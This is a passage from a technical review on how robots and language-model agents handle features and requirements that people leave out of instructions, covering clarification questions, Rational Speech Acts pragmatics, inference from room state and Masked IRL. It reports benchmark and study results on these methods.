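### Asking for a demonstration

A robot can also ask a person to show it something. Merker and colleagues call their system for this ASQ. For each possible set F of features that the person may have neglected, it uses its simulated demonstrators to compute

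P(F | σ²) ∝ P(F) × Π P(σᵢ² | oᵢ)

where σᵢ² is the variance of feature i across the person's demonstrations, and oᵢ is 0 if the feature belongs to F and 1 otherwise. The robot asks about the most probable set.

People ignore most features because they don't matter for the task, so a robot that relied on high variance alone would ask about irrelevant objects such as forks and apples. GPT-5.2 therefore removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. The robot then names one of the remaining features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it refits the weights, it treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature and the original ones as evidence about the others.

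In simulation, each demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then up to five that addressed the robot's request. ASQ's requests led to better rewards than requests about randomly chosen features, whichever feature the demonstrator had neglected. The benefit was less clear when the neglected feature was height above the table, because motions that satisfied the other three features often satisfied that one too, so the robot did well from the start.

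The 12-person study with a real arm compared three requests: one without guidance, one after the robot showed its current best motion, and one that named the feature. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The measure was the change in the true reward of the motions the robot then selected, as a share of the range from worst to best:

| Request | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
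| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its motion | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The differences were statistically significant, but they depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. It treated them as being about the named feature only in the third condition. When Merker and colleagues applied that weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, and when they removed it from the third, the reward there fell by 0.017. The explanation apparently helped mostly by identifying for the learning algorithm which feature the demonstrations were about. That is still a practical benefit, because the robot has no reason to assume the demonstrations are about a particular feature unless it has named one.

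This study did not test with real people whether ASQ can find the gap, because the robot always named the right feature. Naming the feature also did not reduce the reported workload. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance.

Some participants also misread the request. When the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some kept the mug as far away as they could, while others moved closer to show a safe working distance. These demonstrations push the learned weight in opposite directions. Asking "Should I stay away from the laptop?" would have been clearer, and a "no" would have made the demonstrations unnecessary. Merker and colleagues propose first asking whether a feature matters, but their participants already knew that all four features mattered.

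### Whether current models ask

A language model that controls an agent has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. Recent tests suggest that models do this poorly. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. Simulated users with different backgrounds rephrased each task, sometimes leaving out requirements that they would reveal if asked. The models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, about one for every five runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned an omitted requirement.

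Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask the user at least one question before acting did not help. On rephrased tasks, the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks that kept the original, complete wording and required an action such as sending an email, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because simulated users answered with constraints that were not in the instruction. Scoring followed the original instruction, so some actions counted as failures may have been what the user had just asked for.

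Omissions were also not the main cause of failure. Among runs that scored lower than the same model did with the original wording, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never raised. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. Similarly, a coffee robot may learn that tilt matters and still fail to keep the mug level.

In other tests, models asked badly in different ways. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks, a language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any questions. Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of such runs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. This comparison shows that a model can ask frequent and quite specific questions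 without doing well, but it doesn't show that asking less helps, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The software around a model also affects how often an agent asks. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions, over 20,160 runs with missing or ambiguous information. The harness mattered more than the model. A figure such as "23% of sessions" therefore describes a particular setup, and a robot maker could change how often its robot asks without changing models.

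More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, and suggest that it used the extra effort to write a better answer to its own interpretation of the request. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) concludes that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

### Training models to ask

Training improves both the decision to ask and the questions themselves. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They used reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which encourages useful questions. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages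 needless questions.

*CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The second figure is more informative because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. Some other methods in the test asked about equally often but differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

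Training can also reduce the burden on users. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained for software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. It learned to favour task-relevant questions that users could answer. Both criteria would suit a household robot. For example, few owners could answer "What is the maximum acceptable angle of the mug?", even though the question is relevant.

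All these tests concern missing facts or requirements, mostly in software and text. The simulated kitchen test comes closest to involving a missing reward feature, and REVOIR did well on it without any training, using a 2024 language model.

### Tiresome questions

Questions do annoy some people. One of Handa and colleagues' participants complained that a chatbot kept asking the same question in the same way, and another felt that it had its own agenda. Participants in PLGA's study, however, found describing a preference less demanding than correcting a list of features. Both studies used short sessions with paid volunteers, so they are weak evidence about how people would react to a robot that interrupts them every day.

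Interrupting someone with a question seems easier to justify if the robot remembers the answer. In the mug example, knowing whether tilt matters saves an average of 0.28 per delivery, so over a hundred deliveries one question saves as much as cutting 28 metres of travel. A robot that considers only the next delivery will therefore ask too few questions about lasting preferences. But these long-term savings don't justify asking about a preference that changes daily.

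### Answers made up on the spot

A person who has never thought about tilt may still answer confidently. Handa and colleagues asked people to rank features by importance and found that the rankings predicted their choices poorly. In the email study by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, one participant wrote in a description that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. An answer to a question could be just as unreliable as that description.

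The value of information can take this into account. Suppose the owner's answer about tilt is right 80% of the time. If the robot follows it, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.152, so the question is worth about 0.13 instead of 0.28. If the answer is right less than about 63% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the robot does better by taking B whatever the owner says.

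Concrete cases may produce better answers than abstract questions. The robot could show the owner motions A and B and ask which is better. The owner's choice would also give some information about the weight. To check whether an interview had changed people's preferences, Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared the later judgements of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had only written a description. They found no shift, but the comparison was between groups, so it can't show whether each person's answers were stable.

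### Features the agent has not thought of

Like ASQ, Handa and colleagues' system can ask only about features on a fixed list. REVOIR can propose new hypotheses during a conversation, but if no hypothesis mentions tilt, no simulated answer will either. A robot in that position has no basis for preferring B, so it chooses A.

An open question such as "Is there anything I should be careful about?" can reveal a feature that nobody listed. Suppose the owner cares about tilt with probability 0.3 and, if so, mentions it half the time. Choosing A has an expected loss of 0.48, and the open question would halve it, so the question is worth 0.24. The robot would calculate its value as zero, because under the robot's model no answer could change its choice.

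An open question is useful to the robot only if it assigns some probability to considerations it hasn't listed. Ren and colleagues' fifth option reserves probability for plans the model hasn't proposed. If that option was often correct in the calibration scenarios but the model gave it little probability, the threshold falls and the robot asks more often. A similar set of household tasks, with owners' preferences recorded in full, could be used to measure how often a model's list of features is incomplete.

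## What silence in an instruction means

The owner may mention tilt if the robot asks an open question, but a robot also has to act on instructions that come without any conversation. Suppose the owner says "Bring my coffee, and not over my laptop" and walks off. The owner named one hazard, so perhaps they would have mentioned tilt too if it mattered. Or perhaps they thought it was too obvious to mention that the coffee shouldn't spill.

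Several methods already depend on an assumption about what silence means. Goyal and colleagues' LEARN network and the pragmatic learner of Sumers and colleagues both treat a person's silence about something as evidence against it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) uses what people describe as evidence of which features matter, and creates extra training examples by swapping features it treats as irrelevant. If the owner prefers motion B to motion C "because it stays off my laptop", such a learner could create a copy of the comparison in which the mug is tipped in B, and still label B as the better motion. Using a language model's common sense to add tilt to the list of features relies on the opposite assumption, that people leave out what everyone knows.

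### Grice on saying enough and no more

The philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that conversation is normally cooperative, and that listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means beyond the words themselves. Under Grice's cooperative principle, each contribution should be what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice's more specific rules, called maxims, cover quantity, quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear and brief).

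The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. These two requirements lead to different readings of an instruction that doesn't mention tilt. An owner who cares about tilt should say so, which makes silence a sign of indifference. But if the robot already knows that coffee spills, a reminder is unnecessary, and a cooperative owner who cares about tilt will still say nothing.

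Grice's examples show that listeners use background knowledge to interpret what a speaker leaves out. When listeners hear that someone went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door, they assume that the house belonged to somebody else. When someone says "I broke a finger yesterday", they assume that the finger was the speaker's own. They draw these opposite conclusions even though neither sentence specifies whose house or finger it was. Grice also notes that a speaker can cancel such an inference. An owner who adds "and take the usual care" is telling the robot not to infer much from whatever else the instruction omits.

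### Rational Speech Acts

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this reasoning into equations, now known as the Rational Speech Acts model. A listener hears a word w in context C and uses Bayes' rule to infer which object r the speaker meant:

P(r | w, C) = P(w | r, C) P(r) / Σ P(w | r′, C) P(r′)

The prior P(r) is the probability that the speaker would refer to r at all. The other term models the speaker, who favours words that fit few of the objects in view:

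P(w | r, C) = |w|⁻¹ / Σ |w′|⁻¹

Here |w| is the number of objects that w fits, and the sum runs over the words that fit r.

Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use only one word says "blue". Suppose also that the speaker favors specific words, weighting each word that fits by 1 divided by the number of objects it fits. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A speaker who meant the blue circle would say "blue" with probability ½ / (½ + 1) = ⅓, because "circle" fits only one object. If the two blue objects were equally likely beforehand, the listener now gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". A strong prior can outweigh this. If the circle started at 0.7 and the blue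 square at 0.3, the circle would still be more likely after the listener heard "blue", at 0.61.

Frank and Goodman measured each part of the model with a separate group of people. The first group bet on which word a speaker would choose. The second heard that the speaker had used an unknown word and bet on which object the speaker meant, which gave the prior. The third heard the actual word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the third group's. The prior alone did not predict the third group's bets, so people were also using the speaker's choice of word.

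An owner can say as many words as they like, so the effort of saying them matters. *(RSA)²* (2025) gives the speaker's formula with a cost κ for each utterance u:

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α [log P₀(m | u) − κ(u)])

Here m is the intended meaning, and P₀ is the belief of a literal listener, who considers only the words' conventional meaning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains that a larger α makes the speaker more likely to choose the best utterance.

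### Two calculations about tilt

Let p be the probability that tilt matters before the owner speaks, and q the probability that an owner who cares about tilt mentions it. If owners who don't care never bring it up, then

P(tilt matters | silence) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the probability p that an owner cares about tilt is 0.5, and owners who care mention it 90% of the time. Silence then lowers the probability to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. Now suppose nearly everyone cares, so p is 0.95, but owners who care mention tilt only 10% of the time because it is obvious. Silence then lowers the probability only to 0.855 / 0.905, or about 0.945.

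The cost formula can produce both mention rates from the same owner. Take α = 7 and a cost of 0.37 for adding "keep it level". If the owner thinks the robot starts with p = 0.5, the formula gives a 91% chance of mentioning tilt. If the owner thinks the robot starts with p = 0.95, the chance is 10%. Only the owner's opinion of what the robot already knows has changed, not their tastes or their dislike of talking.

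That opinion can be wrong. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that this kind of communication assumes a listener who fills in the unsaid parts by a matching inference. An owner who expects common sense may be talking to a robot that expects explicit orders. The probability after silence depends on both numbers:

| Robot's prior that tilt matters | Owners who care mention it 90% of the time | Owners who care mention it 10% of the time |
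|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| 0.95 | 0.655 | 0.945 |

With the weights used earlier, the robot should take motion B, which keeps the mug level, whenever the probability that tilt matters is above 0.2. Only one probability in the table, 0.091, is low enough to make motion A the better choice. If the robot acts on that figure when 0.945 is correct, it loses an average of 1.49 more than with B. If it acts on 0.945 when 0.091 is correct, it takes the longer route unnecessarily and loses an average of 0.22 more than with A.

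Silence can even raise the probability that the owner cares about a feature. When everyone expects care with coffee, an owner whose mug has a lid has a reason to say "don't worry about tipping it". If half of the indifferent owners say so, silence raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.97. In general, silence lowers the probability only if people who care about the feature are less likely to stay silent than people who don't.

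### Four reasons for leaving a feature out

In the Rational Speech Acts framework, a speaker leaves out a remark when making it isn't worth the effort. An owner may leave out a feature for this reason if they consider it obvious, and pragmatic inference can handle such omissions if the robot's prior resembles the owner's. In the simplest cases, a little common sense is enough. *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) describes a robot that detects when an instruction omits an object the verb requires and chooses a suitable one nearby.

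But what is obvious to one person may not be to another. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), Arthur and Beth both talk about a city, but Arthur takes skyscrapers and smog for granted while Beth expects landscaped greenery. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) contains 400 requests for advice based on situations in United Nations and human rights reports. A child in bonded labour may ask how to treat a burn without explaining the restrictions they live under, because they are normal to the child. A listener who assumes an average user's circumstances will give useless advice. The request may still contain a clue, since an elaborate workaround for a simple problem suggests that the simple solution isn't available.

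Some features are hard to put into words. An owner may dislike the way the arm swings towards them without being able to describe the motion. In the formula, this difficulty keeps even owners who care a great deal from mentioning the feature, so their silence leaves the prior almost unchanged. A robot that accounts for which features are hard to describe can avoid wrongly dismissing them, but it won't learn from the silence what the owner dislikes. It would learn more from a demonstration or from the owner's choice between two motions.

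Other features are unknown to the speaker. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) cites psychological research finding that people seldom state their preferences and instead construct or reveal them by choosing. An owner who has never noticed tilt won't mention it, so q is zero and silence carries no information. Two of Grice's examples show the same limit. When a teacher's reference for a philosophy job praises only the student's English and attendance, the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher must know how good the student is. But when someone asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France", they should conclude that the speaker doesn't know the town.

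Finally, a feature may matter only in a situation nobody foresaw, such as a visitor leaving a hearing aid on the desk. The owner had no intention about the hearing aid when giving the instruction, so the robot can't recover one and has to judge what the owner would want if they saw the desk now. The owner's stated concern for the laptop may help if the robot can work out that the owner wanted to protect electronics from coffee, but the fact that the instruction didn't mention a hearing aid doesn't help.

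### What people leave out when they instruct machines

People leave details out of instructions partly because stating them takes effort. In *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication* (2018), most untrained participants gave a robot instructions as brief as "Place all cups in the tray". One participant began by listing every cup in order, then grew bored and switched to vague phrases. Participants could later write out an explicit order for the objects, so they didn't omit these details because they were unable to express them. *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018) distinguishes instructions that lack information, such as "turn right" with no angle, from those with an ambiguous reference, such as "go to the doorway" when there are several doorways.

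*The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) showed people demonstrations of tasks and asked what they would tell another person to do. As tasks grew, people compressed their instructions more and relied more on the scene. Xu and Wu score an instruction by the share of actions, objects and destinations it covers. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" covers both actions and both objects but neither destination, so it scores four out of six. This measure would miss the omission in the coffee example, because "Put the mug on my desk" gets a full score without mentioning tilt. The participants were also instructing a person, and people may be more explicit with a robot.

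*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios in which users expect something they never state. Someone who says "Delete old documents to free up space" presumably doesn't mean active projects or files without a backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The scenarios show how much damage treating silence as permission can do, but not how often silence means "obviously not". The researchers selected scenarios with unstated requirements, and an author and two experts, rather than users, decided what users would expect.

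### Instructions for now and descriptions for later

What a person leaves out also depends on how far ahead they are thinking. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms, whose colour and pattern determined their value. The guide saw the patch a tourist would visit first and knew whether the tourist would go on to other, unseen patches. For each tourist, the guide picked one message from a menu, either an instruction to take a particular mushroom or a description of how much a feature was worth.

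The researchers modelled the guide as choosing the message that would earn the tourist the most over H patches:

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

When H, the number of patches the tourist will visit, is 1, only the visible patch counts. As H grows, it becomes more useful to describe a feature that matters widely, even if no mushroom in view has it. The 99 participants kept in the analysis chose 2,772 messages and largely followed this pattern, favouring instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when there were more.

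A guide who thinks only about the visible patch has no reason to mention a feature that doesn't appear there. If the laptop is in a bag today, the owner's silence about it is no evidence of what they will want tomorrow. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers the speaker's horizon and the reward together. In later patches, it earned an average of 0.94 per choice, compared with 1.75 for perfect choices. A literal listener earned 0.79, and two listeners that each assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91.

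This supports working out what the speaker had in mind before drawing conclusions from a message. It is weaker evidence about what silence means, because each description on the menu could mention only one feature, so participants had to omit the others, and because most of the improvement over the literal listener came from instructions.

### Ambiguous requests in a shared task

Watching what a person is doing can fill some gaps. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, describe someone who has been putting books in a box and then says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A robot that infers the plan knows to look for a book. Their method, FISER, predicts what the person wants before choosing any actions. They tested it on *HandMeThat* (2023), a simulated household in text form, with four levels of difficulty:

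| What the request requires | People | GPT-4 Turbo with FISER prompts | Small trained model with FISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| Inferring the goal from past actions | 80% | 36% | 74% |
| Also reasoning about the choice of words | 40% | 18% | 52% |
| Guessing, because information is missing | 30% | 17% | 43% |

In the third row, the sofa might hold a book and the only coat in the room, both useful to the person, with more books elsewhere. Someone who wanted the coat could say "the coat", while someone who wanted the book would need to add "from the sofa" to distinguish it from the others. Frank and Goodman modelled this reasoning, yet people chose correctly only 40% of the time. A robot shouldn't assume that owners design their omissions for a listener to decode, since human listeners often fail to decode them.

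The trained model probably did better than people because a program generated the requests, and the model could learn that program's patterns in training. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had no such training. It once fetched a radish for a person making soup, on the grounds that some soups contain radish. The benchmark marked this wrong because its set of human goals didn't link radishes with soup. A reasonable guess about an unstated wish can still differ from what the person, here simulated by a program, wants.

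### Preferences in the state of a room

The state of the owner's desk is also evidence of what the owner wants, and the robot can use it without further instruction. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about vases.

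Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, computes how probable the present state s₀ is under each possible set of weights θ:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), over all trajectories τ that end in s₀

The probability of each trajectory comes from a maximum-entropy model of Alice's behaviour. The algorithm finds the weights that make the observed room most probable and adds them to the reward the robot was given. A factor sets the balance between the two.

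Suppose a careless owner would have stained the desk in any given week with probability ½, while a careful owner never would. Five weeks without a stain are then 32 times as likely with a careful owner as with a careless one. If silence had lowered the probability that tilt matters to 0.09, the clean desk would raise it to 0.76, and the robot would switch from motion A to motion B.

In small grid worlds, the algorithm avoided the vase and inferred from the apples in Alice's basket that she collects apples. It could tell wanted changes from unwanted ones better than a robot that tries to leave everything as it found it. That robot stepped on a moving toy train and broke it, because this kept the train in the same place. However, the algorithm sometimes inferred odd weights. When one of Alice's two batteries was gone and her train was running, it concluded that she wanted the train to run and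 also that she disliked batteries.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. The vase was then equally likely to be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot couldn't infer that she did, and it walked through the vase. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and learned to avoid breaking it. Similarly, a clean desk is no evidence that its owner minds spills if the owner has always used a mug with a lid.

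Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm hand-coded features, including the number of broken vases, and a full model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned features and a learned model that simulates human actions backwards in time. The resulting system reproduced skills of simulated robots from a single state. Somebody or something still has to suggest that the coffee robot look for coffee stains. The robot can then learn from the room about preferences the owner would never think to mention, because the owner's habits already satisfy them.

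### Evidence that would settle the matter

Calculating what silence about a feature means requires a prior for how many people care about it and two mention rates, one for people who care and one for people who don't. None of these studies measured all three for the same household feature. A researcher could measure the mention rates by asking people to instruct a coffee robot in their own words, then having them choose between motions B and D, which differ only in tilt. A separate group that never sees the instructions could estimate how many people care, much as Frank and Goodman measured their prior.

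If tilt usually goes unmentioned because it is obvious, owners who said nothing about it should choose B about as often as those who mentioned it. If silence means indifference, they should choose B about half the time. The answer will probably differ between features, so a robot maker would need mention rates for many of them. Asking the silent owners who chose B why they did so could help separate what they took for granted from what they had never considered or couldn't describe. To study unforeseen situations, the researcher could put a new object on the desk after the owner gives the instruction and let the owner choose again.

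The researcher would also have to repeat the measurements over several weeks of use, because an owner who has seen the robot spill coffee may mention tilt every morning, while one who has watched it carry the mug level for a month has no reason to.

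## Whether proposed features inherit the instruction's omissions

A robot may correctly infer that an owner who doesn't mention tilt probably still cares about it, but the robot can act on that inference only if tilt is on its list of features. In many of the systems described so far, a language model writes or filters that list after reading the instruction. The list inherits the instruction's omission if the model leaves tilt out because the owner didn't mention it.

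To measure whether proposed features inherit an instruction's omissions, one could give a model the same task with and without the words "keep it level". If the model lists tilt as a feature 99% of the time with those words and 90% of the time without them, it usually uses common sense to fill in the omission. If it lists tilt only 20% of the time without them, its list mostly repeats the instruction. Several studies have removed information from instructions and measured the effect, though most used chatbots or software agents.

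### Masks from clear and vague commands

The closest robot experiment is Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues. Its state has 19 numbers. Nine give the gripper's rotation, and the rest give the positions of the gripper, a person, a laptop and the table. GPT-4o takes a command and a description of these numbers, goes through the numbers one by one, and outputs a relevance mask m with an entry mⱼ for each number j.

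A neural network then learns a reward r(s | ℓ) from the state s and the command ℓ. It trains on demonstrations with the usual maximum-entropy loss, plus a penalty:

L_mask = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its jth number. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero for relevant numbers, so the penalty grows only when the reward changes with a number GPT-4o marked as irrelevant. The total loss is L_IRL + λL_mask, with λ set to 10 in simulation and 1 on a real robot.

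Some commands are too vague to yield a good mask. When the command is "Stay away", GPT-5 receives it with the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, then writes a fuller command that explains how the two motions differ. If the demonstration passes higher above the table than the shortest path, GPT-5 might write "Stay away from the table". The idea of comparing a person's motion with a robot's comes from ALGAE. When two readings fit, GPT-5 returns both, and each becomes a training example.

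The simulated people could care about five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 combinations excluding the all-zero one. The networks were trained on 40 of these preferences and adapted to 30 others. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two new motions. Fu and colleagues' approach, which uses the command but no mask, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

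In the test of vague commands, each simulated person cared about only one distance, from the table, the laptop or the person, and wanted it either small or large. The command left out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). In the results below, precision is the share of the numbers the mask kept that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask kept. The last two columns can be calculated approximately from the first two.

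| Command | Precision | Recall | Irrelevant numbers kept, per 10 relevant ones | Relevant numbers hidden, per 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Vague, then rewritten | 0.71 | 0.88 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Vague instructions caused GPT-4o to hide about one in ten relevant numbers and keep about five more irrelevant ones. Keeping an irrelevant number is easier to correct than hiding a relevant one.

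Rewriting the commands removed more than half of the irrelevant numbers but recovered none of the missing ones. According to the paper's caption, every measure improved, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882, a drop small enough to be chance. A likely reason recall didn't improve is that GPT-5 found the right command only 76.4% of the time. Given "Stay away", GPT-4o can keep the positions of all the objects. If GPT-5 wrongly changes the command to "Stay away from the table", the laptop seems irrelevant, so GPT-4o may hide its position.

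### Why vague commands are an easy case

The instruction "Stay away" is visibly incomplete. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, while nothing in a request shows that information is missing. For example, "Bring my coffee, and not over my laptop" is a complete sentence, and nothing in it suggests that it leaves out the tilt of the cup.

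The vague commands also revealed much of the answer. "Table" names the relevant object and omits only whether to stay near it or away from it, which doesn't affect the mask because both depend on the same numbers. "Stay away" omits the object, but with only three candidates the model could include them all. In a kitchen with fifty objects, including every candidate would rule out almost nothing for the learner.

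An instruction can mention one preference and omit another only if the person has at least two. Suppose the owner wants the mug kept level and away from the laptop, but says only "Stay away from the laptop". A mask that follows this command exactly hides all nine rotation numbers, and the penalty then trains the reward to ignore tilt. The rewriting step doesn't help, because it is meant for vague commands and this one is clear. GPT-5's prompt also instructs it to keep the original wording and to explain the motion in terms of the table, the laptop and the person, so nothing in the prompt would lead it to add "keep the mug level".

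Masked IRL could therefore make an omission worse, because without a mask the network could still learn about tilt from the demonstrations.

### Deleting features or discouraging them

Whether demonstrations can still restore tilt depends on how the system uses the mask. Besides the softer penalty, Hwang and colleagues tried setting the masked numbers to zero, much as LGA blanks out parts of an image. With correct masks, both methods beat the version without a mask. With GPT-4o's masks, zeroing did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty kept its advantage.

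The difference is easiest to calculate if the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Adding noise to number j changes the reward by wⱼ times the noise, and the noise has an average size of ½, so each state adds λ|wⱼ|/2 to the loss for every masked number. This is the penalty used in the lasso, a statistical method that keeps a weight at zero unless a nonzero value improves the fit to the data by more than the penalty it adds.

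Suppose tilt is one such number in the mug example, and the robot already has the right weights for length and laptop time. The owner demonstrates motion B, which keeps the mug level. With no weight on tilt, the robot gives motion A a probability of about 0.60. A has four units of tilt, so the robot expects an average tilt of 2.4. The demonstration has none, so the maximum-entropy update pushes the tilt weight down with a strength of 2.4. If the penalty is 3 per unit of weight, it outweighs this push, so the weight stays at zero and the robot chooses A. Deleting tilt is like setting an infinite penalty, which also keeps the weight at zero. If the penalty is 1, the weight falls to about −0.37, which is enough for the robot to choose B.

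Hwang and colleagues then tested the method on a real arm, which two experts guided by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. They used each learned reward to choose a motion and measured how far that motion's true reward fell short of the best available. This shortfall was 59.4% smaller than with Fu and colleagues' approach when the masks were correct and 44.8% smaller when GPT-4o produced them. Errors in GPT-4o's masks therefore removed about a quarter of the improvement. The learned rewards also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers, but this is weaker evidence of success because the penalty trains for it directly.

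The researchers set λ by hand, so the robot trusts a bad mask as much as a good one. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, let the data decide how far to trust a language model's opinion. In their method, the model rates the importance of each feature, for example from 1 to 5. If gⱼ is the rating of feature j, the prior probability that it matters is

θⱼ = s · gⱼ^η / (average of g^η over all features)

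where s is the share of features expected to matter and η sets the influence of the ratings. When η is 1, a feature rated 5 is five times as likely to matter as one rated 1. When η is 0, the ratings have no effect. The method starts with even odds that η is 0 and updates them as it fits the data.

In simulations with 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered, Skinner and colleagues gave the method artificial ratings of varying quality. Good ratings cut the error to about a quarter of its level without them, and random ones did almost no harm. LLM-Lasso, an earlier method that builds the ratings into the lasso's penalty, had errors up to 1.64 times those of the ordinary lasso when the ratings were mediocre. It also used the data to choose how much weight to give the ratings, but did so less reliably. A soft mask is therefore safest when the system can reliably detect that the mask is wrong.

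*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows how a language model's uncertain judgement about a feature can still come close to excluding it. The robot learns from demonstrations and then asks a person to choose between motions. A language model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and the higher the estimate, the more tightly the robot's prior holds that feature's weight near zero. The prior also keeps the weights of poorly demonstrated features uncertain. In simulation, it outperformed the standard prior by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions.

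With each question, the robot can also tell the person which poorly demonstrated features to focus on. It then assumes that the other features didn't influence the choice, which lets it learn more about the ones it named. But if the language model has wrongly dismissed tilt, the person's choices can no longer correct the mistake.

### How often models supply what a prompt leaves out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured more directly whether a model's output inherits a prompt's omissions, though they studied written answers instead of reward features. They collected 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. The researchers rotated which ten were stated so they could compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without being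 told.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Still, in 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, model and prompt, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather.

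That difference probably matters for robots too. Keeping coffee in its mug is a standing expectation, like a tidy format, but avoiding a hearing aid matters only when someone, such as a visitor, has left one on the desk. A model has to detect the hearing aid before it can apply common sense to it.

The models' guesses were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts between requirements, the rate at which models met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 7.9% across prompts, compared with 0.8% for a stated one. A model update was also nearly twice as likely to lower this rate by more than 20% for an unstated requirement as for a stated one. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable answers, with the prompt unchanged. Similarly, an update to the model behind a coffee robot could remove the robot's tilt feature.

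Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt contained 19 requirements. Current models may guess more unstated requirements and follow longer lists than these older ones, but newer models don't always guess better than their predecessors. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, GPT-5 met every unstated requirement 44.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%.

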